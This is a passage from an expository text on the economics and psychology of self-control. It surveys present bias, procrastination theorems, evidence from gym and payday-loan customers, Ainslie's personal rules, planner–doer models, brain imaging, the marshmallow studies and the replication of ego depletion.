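When present bias is small, each delay is a small mistake, but a naive person can repeat it. Suppose someone with β = 0.99 has a chore that becomes 1 percent more laborious every day. Tomorrow's effort counts as 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999 of today's, so she puts the chore off, intending to do it tomorrow. If nothing forces her to act for a year, the chore becomes about 38 times as laborious.

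In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren (2014) asked how bad such planning can get in general. They represent a task as a network of states joined by steps, each with a cost. At every state, a naive planner picks the route to the goal that seems to have the lowest total cost, counting the next step's cost in full and multiplying all later costs by β. She takes one step, then plans again. The ratio of her total cost to the lowest possible cost can grow exponentially with the number of states. This happens when the cost of finishing rises at each step by any factor below 1/β, as in the chore example. With β = 0.7 and a factor of 1.4, ten delays multiply the cost by 29.

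That example has the structure of a story Akerlof told about himself. He had a parcel to send, and every day for months he decided to send it the next day. If sending it takes 10 units of effort and each day's delay adds 1 more, then with β = 0.7 he compares 10 today with 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 for tomorrow, so he puts it off every morning. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any task with an exponentially large waste must contain a large copy of this structure, a chain of states where the person could finish at each one but does not. They conjectured that this structure is also the worst case, and Tang, Teng and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Computational Issues in Time-Inconsistent Planning*.

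The same model accounts for people who work on something and then give up. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, a student must finish two projects in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two, and passing is worth 16. With β = 1/2, she does neither project in the first week. In the second, doing one project now and one later looks like 4 + 4/2 = 6 units of effort, while leaving both to the end looks like 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she again does neither. In the last week she faces 9 units of effort for a reward she discounts to 8, and she drops the course. She would have finished if the instructor had required one project by the end of week 2.

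Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that a sophisticated person never abandons a task halfway, because she can tell beforehand whether she will finish and does not start if she won't. They also prove that her total cost is never more than 1/β times the minimum, however long the task is. With β = 0.7, that is at most 43 percent above the minimum. A naive person makes a new mistake at every step, whereas a sophisticated person decides on the whole delay at once, knowing when it will end.

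Kleinberg and colleagues show that this protection does not extend to someone who underestimates her bias, who can do as badly as a fully naive person. Someone who overestimates it still has a limit on her losses. The results reverse for tasks in which a person collects rewards instead of incurring costs. A naive person always collects at least a share β of the best possible total, but a sophisticated one may end up with an exponentially small fraction of it, because she reasons like the moviegoer who chose the mediocre film.

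These theorems describe the worst tasks anyone could design, so we can infer little from them about ordinary ones. Real chores seldom keep getting harder at the rate the worst case requires, and Akerlof's delay in sending his parcel ended when a friend offered to send it along with some others. People may also learn from experience. O'Donoghue and Rabin take this objection seriously but doubt that learning is enough, since people who know they are usually too optimistic about finishing projects can still be too optimistic about the current one. They also doubt the sophisticated person's collapse, because it depends on a long chain of certain predictions about oneself, and they suspect a little uncertainty would weaken it.

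### Gym members and payday borrowers

DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), looked for signs of naivety in the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. With the passes, they would have saved an average of $600 over their membership.

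Present bias alone does not explain this. Crawford (2015) notes in *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I* that people who correctly predicted how seldom they would go would not have joined on these terms. But someone who expects to go eight times a month thinks a flat fee of $70 is a bargain, because single visits would come to $80.

A sophisticated person might also choose the monthly contract because each visit is free once she has paid the fee, which leaves her with one less excuse for staying at home. This could explain some of the overpayment, but it fits badly with how members left. The monthly contract renews automatically until the member cancels, and DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members on it were 17 percent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a year at a time. Crawford adds that people let time pass between their last visit and their cancellation,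 and that those who had overpaid most in the first months tended to wait longest. A person who pays for encouragement has no reason to keep paying after she has stopped going, whereas a naive person does if she believes that she will start again next month or cancel tomorrow.

Naivety about present bias is only one possible reason for a poor forecast. Ericson and Laibson note that people may also underestimate their own procrastination because, for example, they are overconfident about the effort a task will take or remember earlier delays poorly. A new member who misjudges how tired she will be after work may sign the same contract without any present bias.

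A payday loan is a small, expensive loan due on the borrower's next payday, and many people who repay one soon take out another. Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman asked customers of a large American payday lender how likely they were to borrow again, and compared their answers with what the customers then did. The least experienced quarter underestimated the likelihood, while the other three quarters were right on average. Borrowers would also pay a premium for a reward they would receive only if they stayed out of debt, which suggests they knew they would be tempted.

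Experience is the obvious explanation for the difference between the groups, since borrowers whose loans come due every few weeks have frequent chances to learn. But the experienced borrowers may also differ because they are the people who chose to continue. They still borrowed despite their foresight, which is consistent with the model, in which a sophisticated person can make a choice she knows she will regret.

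A more recent experiment, *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), compared requiring borrowers to make structured payments with letting them choose. Borrowers who would not have chosen structured payments seemed to benefit from them anyway, as one would expect of naive people who do not know they need them. But the survey measure of present bias did not explain these gains or predict who chose structured payments. If anything, the gains ran against the naivety explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant.

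The survey's measure of present bias may partly explain this. It compared a choice between payments tomorrow and in a month with a choice between payments in three months and in four. If only today counts as the present, both questions involve only future payments, so β cancels from both and the survey cannot detect present bias. The questions were also hypothetical and about money.

Measuring foresight is harder still, because economists need evidence of what people expected as well as what they did. O'Donoghue and Rabin wrote in 2015 that researchers had often found signs of some naivety or some sophistication, but seldom had data clean enough to say how much of each. That year, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed to have proved that partial naivety could be inferred from choices alone under certain conditions. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete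 Choice Models* (2025), later work showed that their main claim had no content and that its proof was incorrect, though the inference may still prove possible in a model like theirs. Asking people for a forecast avoids the problem. Allcott and his colleagues did this, as do laboratory experiments that estimate β̂.

### How firms profit from naivety

A gym that charges a flat fee earns money from members who overestimate how often they will visit. It can do this without deceiving anyone about its prices, because the contract would be good value if customers went as often as they expect to.

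Credit offers more scope, because a lender can charge for something a naive borrower does not expect to do, such as paying late. Suppose that repaying a loan on time costs the borrower 50 units of satisfaction next month, and repaying a month late costs her 65. When she signs, she prefers to repay on time, since both dates lie in the future and 50 is less than 65. When the payment falls due, if her β is 0.7, she compares 50 now with 0.7 × 65 = 45.5 later, and pays late.

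A naive borrower does not foresee this, so she ignores the penalty of 15 when she compares lenders. A lender can raise it to just over 21 before she starts paying on time, because 50/0.7 is about 71. A higher penalty would make her pay on time, as she planned, which would help her and earn the lender nothing. The most profitable penalty is therefore the highest one she will still incur. A sophisticated borrower foresees that she would pay late under such a contract, so she judges it by its full cost.

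Competition does not protect naive borrowers either. Lenders compete on the terms that customers look at, and they can use income from penalties to make those terms more attractive. Lenders may end up earning no unusual profits, yet borrowers still take loans they would refuse if they correctly predicted when they would repay. Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi developed a theory of such markets in 2010. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) studies the same question for borrowers who are uncertain how they will discount in the future and overestimate how patient they will be. A central finding is that people borrow too much and repay too late, judged by the preferences of a long-run self without present bias.

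## One self after another: bargaining with one's future choices

A sophisticated person in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model takes her later choices as given and can only plan around them. Yet people sometimes resist an immediate temptation even when nothing stops them from giving in. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie tries to explain how, treating the will as a bargaining situation among a person's successive interests. He argues that people resist by treating today's choice as a precedent. Someone who believes that giving in today means giving in every time has a whole series of rewards at stake.

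### Choosing a whole series at once

Suppose a person discounts by Mazur's formula with k = 1 per day, so that V = A/(1 + D), and can have 60 now or 100 tomorrow. The 100 is worth 100/2 = 50 to her, so she takes the 60. Now suppose the same choice comes up every 5 days, and she has to settle the next five choices today.

| Days until the choice | Value today of the 60 | Value today of the 100 | Running total, sooner rewards | Running total, later rewards |
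|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 14.3 | 70 | 64.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

When she considers the five choices together, she prefers the later rewards. By waiting, she loses 10 in the first choice but gains about 11 over the other four, where the curve is so flat that one more day of delay hardly matters. Psychologists call this grouping of choices bundling.

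Bundling never changes the choice of an exponential discounter. If each day multiplies value by δ, the two totals are

60(1 + δ⁵ + δ¹⁰ + …) and 100δ(1 + δ⁵ + δ¹⁰ + …).

The brackets are identical, so she is still comparing 60 with 100δ, however many choices she adds. With δ = 0.5, the sooner reward is worth 60 and the later one 50 in a single choice, and the totals over five choices are 61.9 and 51.6.

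Under the beta-delta model, bundling can work even faster than under the hyperbola. A person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 also takes 60 now over 100 tomorrow, but two choices together are worth 60 + 30 = 90 if she takes the sooner rewards and 50 + 50 = 100 if she waits. Ainslie concedes that bundling can help such a person, but he objects that a δ near 1 assumes the patience that a theory of self-control ought to explain, since infants and animals discount steeply. He compares a hyperbolic and an exponential curve that both value a reward of 10 units at 1 unit when it is 10 periods away. Ten such rewards, arriving 10 periods apart, are together worth 3.08 on the hyperbola but only 1.11 on the exponential curve. So someone who starts out very impatient gains much more from bundling if she discounts hyperbolically.

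### Experiments on bundling

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on students in 2001, in an experiment described in Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). Kirby and Guastello first used auctions to find, for each student, two sums payable six days apart that produced a preference reversal. They then offered the choice with the smaller sum payable immediately, and announced that the same choice would recur every ten days, five times in all.

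| What the students were told | Share switching to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| They could choose afresh each time | 33% |
| The same, and today's choice best indicates all the others | 46% |
| Today's choice settles all five | 84% |

The arithmetic of bundling predicts the 84 percent. Ainslie's theory of willpower depends more on the other two rows, where the students could still change their minds. A third of them switched merely because they knew that the choice would recur. Telling them that it set a precedent raised the share from 33 to 46 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

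Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and others repeated the money experiment in 2010 with students, half of whom smoked. The smokers became more patient when they had to choose for the whole series, and also when the experimenters merely suggested that the first choice predicted the rest. The non-smokers did not change. Ainslie thinks they may already have been controlling their impulses. According to the review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019), three of the four bundling experiments it found made people more patient.

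Rats respond to bundling too. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between a smaller, immediate amount of sugar water and a larger, delayed one. In the bundled condition, each press delivered the chosen reward three times in a row. When the two options were close in value, the rats chose the larger reward more often in this condition. Bundling therefore probably doesn't work only through culture or reasoning. But a rat that gets three rewards for one press doesn't have to trust its later choices, so the experiment doesn't test whether precedents work.

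Another weakness of the human experiments was that five payments add up to more money than one, so the magnitude effect could account for some of the added patience. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, ruled this out by keeping the totals fixed. They asked 252 American adults to choose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay to find how long each person would wait. They then divided the same totals into three or nine instalments. People would wait longer for the larger sum when it came in instalments, and longest when there were nine. The increase was close to what Mazur's formula predicted, although the data were not precise enough to establish a match. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) found that the effect in smokers was stronger for losses. Losses may matter more for health, since the delayed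 result of smoking is a loss.

Reminding people that a choice will recur could also backfire. Some consumer researchers argue that a person who sees today's breakfast as the first of several is more likely to choose something tasty but unhealthy, because she can tell herself she will eat properly on the other days.

### The present choice as a precedent

Outside the laboratory, a person doesn't have to make one choice for the whole series. She can take the 60 today and resolve to wait every time after that, as naive people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model repeatedly do. The table shows how much she values each combination today in the five-choice example.

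| | She waits on the later occasions | She gives in on the later occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Waits today | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| Gives in today | 93.0 | 82.1 |

Whatever she does later, giving in today is worth 10 more to her. But if she reasons like this every time, she ends up with 82.1 instead of 83.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. When two people face the same dilemma repeatedly, each may cooperate for fear that the other will otherwise defect next time. Ainslie thinks that a person's successive selves can reach a similar truce. If she expects her later choices to follow today's, only two cells of the table are open to her, resisting every time (83.0) and giving in every time (82.1). He calls a resolution that works this way a personal rule.

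The expectation has to be strong. Suppose that waiting today raises the probability that she will also wait on the later occasions by p. She then gives up 10 for an expected gain of about 11p, so p must be above 0.91. If there are ten choices in the series, p need only exceed 0.61. It also helps if the series has no known end. With a fixed number of choices, she has nothing left to protect at the last one and takes the 60. If she is sophisticated enough to foresee this, she has nothing to protect at the choice before it either, and the same reasoning ends the truce at every earlier choice. Personal rules are better suited to sobriety and good health, because there is always more of them to lose.

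Ainslie's main argument that people treat their choices as precedents is a thought experiment he devised with John Monterosso. In it, a smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to refuse only if her future smoking is still in doubt. The angel's two messages correspond to the two columns of the table, and giving in is worth more in both.

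The thought experiment relies on the reader's intuition about the smoker. Ainslie admits that there is little controlled evidence, and that people seldom describe their own choices as test cases unless a story like this one prompts them.

### Can a later self punish an earlier one?

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a person's successive selves are not like two players who meet repeatedly. Someone who cheats a trading partner today may have to deal with that partner tomorrow. But a later self can neither punish nor reward an earlier one, who has already had her drink or cigarette, so it is unclear why the earlier self should cooperate.

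Ainslie agrees that later selves have no motive to retaliate, but he argues that a loss of confidence has the same effect as retaliation. A recovering alcoholic who takes one drink finds it harder to believe that she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason to refuse the next one. In the example above, a person who has lapsed and now expects to keep lapsing is in the right-hand column, where waiting is worth 72.1 and giving in 82.1. She gives in for her own benefit, but the earlier self had counted on the later rewards when she chose, so the prospect of losing them could deter that self just as a punishment would.

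This answers Bratman only if a single lapse changes what a person expects. If she already knows exactly how steeply she discounts, she learns nothing new from her own choice. She could also forgive herself. After a lapse, a fresh start under the same rule is again worth 83.0 against 82.1, so she has good reason to start again, and if she can foresee that, she loses nothing beyond today by lapsing. Bénabou and Tirole raise this difficulty about models in which a person knows her own preferences and keeps to a rule only because she would abandon it after a lapse. They add that such models allow infinitely many outcomes.

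Ainslie wrote in 1992 that people often don't know what they will choose in the future, and that their past behaviour is the best information they have. Bénabou and Tirole find him unclear about why one lapse makes another more likely, and they build a model from his remark.

### Learning about one's own willpower

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person doesn't know how strong her willpower is. She finds out when she is tempted, but later can't recall how strong the craving was or how she weighed it. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that people remember pain, hunger and craving poorly once the feeling has passed. Because she does remember what she did, she would later take a lapse as a sign of weak willpower, and she may resist temptation to avoid that.

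Suppose that someone is trying not to drink on two successive evenings. The numbers here are illustrative.

- If she starts drinking at once, she gets 3 units of satisfaction.
- If she tries to abstain but gives up, the evening is worth 4.
- If she holds out, she gets 11 units later but suffers 3 units of craving, so the evening is worth 8.

Her willpower is either strong, with β = 0.6 during the craving, or weak, with β = 0.4. Holding out brings 11 − 4 = 7 more units of later benefit than giving up. In the same units, the craving counts as 3/0.6 = 5 if her willpower is strong and 3/0.4 = 7.5 if it is weak. If this evening were all that mattered, she would hold out only if her willpower were strong.

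On the second evening, she first has to decide whether to try. Drinking is immediately tempting at this point too, and with a β of 0.6, its pleasure of 3 counts as 3/0.6 = 5. Trying is worth 8 if she is strong and 4 if she is weak, so she tries only if she thinks the chance that she is strong is at least 25 percent. If she remembers giving up the evening before, she concludes that she is weak and starts drinking at once, which leaves her with 3 instead of the 4 she would have got by trying.

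A weak-willed person who lapses on the first evening would therefore lose 1 unit on the second. Her craving exceeds the benefit of holding out by only 7.5 − 7 = 0.5, so she holds out if she began with enough confidence to be worth protecting. If she had less than an even chance of remembering the lapse, the expected loss would fall below 0.5 and she would give up. This could explain why people who write down what they eat or spend control themselves better, although the record doesn't prevent them from doing anything.

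The model implies that a child whose parents force her to behave learns nothing about her own willpower. If her confidence is already low, she may reach adulthood without trusting herself enough to try to control herself.

Ainslie welcomes Bénabou and Tirole's conclusions but finds their assumptions roundabout. In his view, hyperbolic curves already give a person a reason to predict her own behaviour, and a lapse can matter even if she remembers her motives. But Bénabou and Tirole have a clearer answer to the problem of self-forgiveness. Their drinker can't make a fresh start just by deciding to, because she has learned something about herself that makes trying seem not worthwhile.

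### What personal rules cost

A rule that rests on precedent invites excuses. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve wouldn't affect the rest of the year, and then that the same is true of her birthday, other people's birthdays and Saturdays. If she persuades herself that an occasion doesn't count, she can drink and still have faith in the rule.

Ainslie thinks it is hardest to find excuses for breaking a rule with a bright line, such as never drinking. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath say that abstaining that day takes little effort. Dieters and spendthrifts have no such line, since everyone has to eat and spend some money. According to figures Ainslie cites, most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stop, but only 5 percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The comparison fits his theory, but hunger and metabolism could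 also account for much of the difference.

Bright lines make rules rigid, and Bénabou and Tirole show why a person might follow a rule even when breaking it would be sensible. Someone who has resolved to jog every day would do better to stay home in a storm. But if she won't be able to tell later whether the storm was a good reason or an excuse, she may go out anyway to avoid looking weak to herself. They suggest that misers, workaholics and people with anorexia behave this way, and that such people can appear to care too much about the future when they are afraid of caring too little.

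Some people seem to know that their rules are too strict. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, who asked people which prize they would want if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or greater value. They explained that they would otherwise have spent the cash on something like rent.

The more a person stakes on a rule, the more she loses when she breaks it. One drink may convince an alcoholic that her sobriety is over and lead to a binge. Ainslie describes two ways people limit the damage, both with drawbacks. They may avoid noticing the lapse, or they may give up self-control in one area to protect it in others, as when a smoker decides that she has to smoke after meals. The exception she made to her rule then feels like a compulsion.

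## Two selves at once: planner and doer

On Tuesday evening the office worker lies on her sofa, wanting to sleep but wishing she wanted to exercise. In the beta-delta model she has only one set of preferences at that moment, and they favour the nap. They conflict with the preferences she had on Monday, when she made the plan, but no longer has. The bargaining selves in Ainslie's account also exist at different times.

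Other economists treat the conflict as one between two selves that exist at the same time. They took the idea partly from Donald McIntosh, who in a 1969 book on the foundations of human society distinguished purposes that change over time from purposes that conflict at the same time. He thought self-control made no sense unless the mind had at least two partly independent sources of motivation. Ericson and Laibson find an older version in Adam Smith, who contrasted people's short-sighted passions with an inner spectator that cares as much about a pleasure next year as about one now.

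### Selves that take turns

In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) recalls seeing a film about an Antarctic expedition as a boy and resolving to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. Every night he woke up cold and swore to put the blanket back the next day. But at bedtime he was warm again and thinking about Antarctica, so he always left it off.

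Schelling's warm boy and cold boy kept coming back, unlike Strotz's Monday self, who never returns. They also wanted different things, and Schelling doubted that different discount rates could explain this. For discounting to explain why someone furiously scratches a rash, that person would have to discount the future by something like 100 percent an hour. A man who resolves in December to run before breakfast may just have forgotten how unpleasant running is, rather than caring more about his old age than he will in January.

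Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, separates conflicts between selves from ordinary changes of mood. A person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want dinner, but he can still choose a sensible dinner because he respects the appetite he will have by then. He behaves as if a manager inside him treated all his moods fairly. When selves conflict, there is no such manager. A traveller who knows he will want to watch the late film may ask for a room without a television, and even pay extra for it, to frustrate his later wish.

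Schelling's two selves both persist, but only one is in command at a time. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1984) noted that this makes it peculiarly hard for them to negotiate, because they can never meet. Each can only prepare for the other's turn, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room.

### One planner, many doers

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), an early version of their 1981 paper, Shefrin and Thaler model a person as a planner that coexists with a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls that period's spending and cares only about the satisfaction it brings. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers but can't spend anything itself. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend everything immediately.

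Strotz compared a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate for a year and then dies. Shefrin and Thaler describe this as a set of doers without a planner, although each of Strotz's brothers cares somewhat about the others. They argue that a change in preferences doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to restrict his later choices. Suppose a man wants fish at three in the afternoon but knows he will want meat at dinner. If he shops at three, he has no obvious reason to buy fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. In their model, the planner makes that judgement.

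The planner can restrain a doer in two ways. It can impose a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, which limits spending but lets the doer enjoy what it spends. Or it can make the doer feel guilty, so that spending becomes less enjoyable and the doer stops sooner. But guilt also spoils the spending that the planner approves of. Rules avoid this problem, but they are inflexible.

Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires a loan officer. When the owner handled loans himself, he interviewed applicants as well as checking their credit scores, because he learned something from meeting them. The loan officer may judge people just as well, but he doesn't keep the profits, so he may be careless or lend to his friends. So the owner may do better to ban interviews and rely on the scores.

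If people have the same problem with themselves, they should sometimes follow crude rules even when these cost them money. Shefrin and Thaler mention students who refuse subsidised loans at 3 percent, although they could profit by putting the money in a savings account. Other people borrow against their own savings at a higher rate than the savings earn. Both habits fit the theory, but a dislike of debt could explain the students' refusal just as well.

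### Hot and cold modes

In Shefrin and Thaler's model, the doer is always equally short-sighted, but real temptations come and go. Loewenstein argued in 1996 that hunger, pain, anger and craving can crowd out almost every other concern while they last. He added that people in a calm, or "cold", state underestimate how much a "hot" state will change their behavior.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel built a theory of addiction on a similar distinction in 2004. Their addict is usually in a cold mode and chooses what is best for him. Cues, such as a place where he used to take the drug, can put him into a hot mode, in which he takes it whether or not he would have wanted to in the cold mode. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, point out that self-control in this theory takes no effort in the cold mode and is impossible in the hot one.

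The addict can still influence how often he enters the hot mode. Suppose an evening in a bar is worth 5 to him, an evening at home is worth 3, and a relapse is worth −10. If the chance of a relapse is 30 percent in the bar and 5 percent at home, the bar is worth 5 − 3 = 2 on average and home is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. He stays at home, even though he would enjoy the bar more and feels no craving when he decides. He can behave this way without discounting the future at all.

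### Paying to steer oneself

In Fudenberg and Levine's own model, self-control is always possible but has a price. A person has one patient long-run self and a new short-run self in each period. They enjoy the same things, but the short-run self cares only about the current period. Each period has two steps:

1. The long-run self decides how much self-control to exert. This changes what the short-run self wants, but makes the period less satisfying for both.
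2. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best.

The long-run self can't settle in advance how much self-control it will exert in later periods. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of self-control is proportional to the immediate satisfaction the person gives up. If the most enjoyable option is worth m to her now and she does something worth u, the cost is γ(m − u), where γ measures how hard she finds self-control.

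Suppose again that exercise requires 6 units of effort from the office worker today and brings her 8 units of well-being later, that a nap is worth zero, and that δ = 1. Let γ be 0.5. The table compares deciding on Tuesday with making a binding arrangement on Monday, such as promising a friend who will collect her.

| | Decides on Tuesday | Binds herself on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | −6 | −6 |
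| Cost of self-control | −0.5 × 6 = −3 | 0 |
| Later benefit | +8 | +8 |
| Value of exercising | −1 | +2 |
| Outcome | Naps | Exercises |

Making the arrangement on Monday takes no self-control, because neither exercise nor a nap on Tuesday affects Monday's short-run self. On Tuesday she doesn't have to resist a nap, because the arrangement has ruled it out. In the model, she therefore indulges when she chooses for now and shows restraint when she chooses for later, although her long-run self's preferences never change.

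If she decides on Tuesday, she exercises only when the benefit is more than (1 + γ) times the effort. A person with present bias would make the same choice if her β were 1/(1 + γ), which is about 0.67 here. An economist needs a more complicated decision to tell the two models apart.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's moviegoer must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. With β = 1/2 and full awareness of his bias, he writes the report in week 2. The corresponding γ in Fudenberg and Levine's model is 1, so missing one of the first three films is a loss of twice its value, or 6, 10 or 16. In the last week he has no choice and therefore no temptation to resist, so missing the best film is a loss of only 13. The long-run self counts all these losses in full and has him write the report in week 1. If γ were above 10/3, he would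 leave it until week 4.

Fudenberg and Levine conclude that, except in a knife-edge case, the moviegoer never plans to write in a middle week. They report that some readers think this prediction is wrong, since people often put off a task for a while and then do it. They reply that real tasks involve uncertainty. If the moviegoer doesn't know in advance how good each film will be, he can sensibly wait for a bad one, and he waits longer on average if he finds self-control harder.

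### Cash, cake and the length of the present

Fudenberg and Levine use the same model to explain why people are cautious about small gambles. In their example, a person chooses at the bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. Nothing at the bank is tempting, so the long-run self can limit the evening's spending by limiting the cash. If she wins a small sum at the nightclub, she spends all of it there. Someone with $300 in her pocket and $300,000 in the bank may therefore refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, because she compares both amounts with her $300. She would save most of a large win, so she judges large gambles against her total wealth and can accept one with good odds and payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine conjecture that this difference between small and large sums could also explain the magnitude effect.

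They are less sure why money should tempt anyone in an experiment, since nobody can enjoy it immediately. They suggest that people have learned to treat money as a cue for pleasure, but leave the question open.

An experiment with real food provides better evidence that self-control takes effort. In 1999, Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number with either two or seven digits, walk to a table and choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the desserts in front of them, 63 percent of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two. When they saw only photographs, the shares were 45 and 42 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fudenberg and Levine infer that memorising and resisting cake draw on the same mental resources, and that each further bit of self-control takes more effort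 than the last.

In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) show that the predictions of their original model depend too much on exactly when a person makes a decision. If the short-run self cares only about the current period and a period lasts ten minutes, a dessert that arrives in fifteen minutes does not tempt it. They correct this by having the short-run self care a little about the near future.

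### What brain scans show

If two systems compete for control, researchers might be able to find them in the brain. In 2004, Samuel McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for them by scanning people's brains as they chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Several regions associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the payments was immediate. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of when the payments were due. When these parts were more active relative to the reward regions, people tended to choose the later payment. McClure and his colleagues concluded that separate systems value immediate and delayed rewards, and Fudenberg and Levine cited the study in support of their model.

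But people also value an immediate payment more than the same payment later, so a region that responds to value of any kind would show the same pattern. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this possibility in 2007. They offered people $20 immediately or a larger amount later, and used each person's choices to estimate how steeply that person discounted delayed payments. They found that activity in much the same reward regions tracked how much each person valued the delayed payment. If these regions belonged to an impatient doer, their activity should have fallen with delay faster than the person's choices implied, but it did not.

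Later research has focused on control rather than rival values. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Rangel scanned dieters and found a value signal in the medial prefrontal cortex. In dieters who resisted unhealthy food, this signal reflected health as well as taste, and part of the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active. In 2010, Bernd Figner and his colleagues briefly disrupted people's left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. People then chose immediate rewards more often but didn't rate them as more attractive.

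These studies disagree about whether control changes values or acts on the choice afterwards. Both fit a common value signal with a separate means of control better than they fit two systems that each value rewards in their own way. They don't rule out two-self models, because a single signal could combine information from several sources. Hare's dieters even resemble Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self, which exercises control by changing what the person wants.

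### Marshmallows

In the late 1960s the psychologist Walter Mischel began to study how young children resist temptation. He and his colleagues offered children at a Stanford nursery school one treat, such as a marshmallow, or two if they waited alone until the experimenter returned. The children waited much longer when the treats were out of sight or when they thought about something else.

Mischel distinguished between deciding to wait and managing to wait. Shefrin and Thaler assign the decision to the planner and the waiting to the doer. Covering a marshmallow doesn't change how much a child will enjoy two of them later, so if it helps the child wait, it probably does so by making the wait easier, as models with a cost of self-control would predict.

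The studies became famous because Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported in 1990 that children who had waited longer went on to get higher scores in American college entrance tests. In one group of 35, the correlation between waiting time and the mathematics score was 0.57. This suggested that the waiting test measured a lasting capacity for self-control.

Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan found a much weaker relationship in 2018, in a larger study that focused on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute of waiting at age four predicted achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. The association was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by another two-thirds when they controlled for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Waiting time was even less closely related to behaviour at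 15.

Follow-ups into adulthood have been more discouraging. Daniel Benjamin, Mischel and others surveyed 113 of the Stanford children once they had reached their late forties, and found an average correlation of 0.02 between their waiting times and 11 outcomes, such as wealth and education. In 2024 Jessica Sperber and her colleagues reported that waiting time in the sample Watts had used did not reliably predict how people were doing at 26.

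Measures taken from adults are not much better. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) found that measures of time preference and self-regulation almost always explain less than 5 percent of the differences in people's economic behaviour. These findings make it doubtful that each person has a single level of willpower, such as a fixed γ, that applies to sweets, schoolwork and savings alike. They do not contradict Mischel's finding that hiding a treat makes waiting easier.

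### Does willpower run out?

Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed in 1998 that people have a limited supply of self-control, which runs down as they use it. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Those who had to eat radishes instead of the biscuits later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 for those who had eaten the biscuits. Psychologists call this effect ego depletion. By 2010 they had tested it almost 200 times, and a review put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

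Many of those tests were small, and journals were more likely to publish the successful ones. Martin Hagger and others therefore organised a test in 2016 that 23 laboratories ran to the same plan, with more than 2,000 participants in total. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Some psychologists objected that the first task had not required enough self-control. But in 2021 Kathleen Vohs and others used tasks chosen with the advice of specialists, and found an effect of only 0.06 across 36 laboratories. Another project that year, with 12 laboratories, found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.10. Any depletion from a few minutes of laboratory work is therefore probably slight.

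This matters for Fudenberg and Levine because they cited the research on depletion as a reason to think that self-control gets harder with use. Their 2012 model also includes how much self-control a person has exerted recently. The cake experiment gives them some independent support, but its participants were doing two things at once, so it doesn't show that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it afterwards.

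### Are the selves little people?

An inner person, which philosophers call a homunculus, would not explain someone's weak will if that inner person were weak-willed too. If the planner needed willpower to stick to its plans, it would need its own planner, and so on without end.

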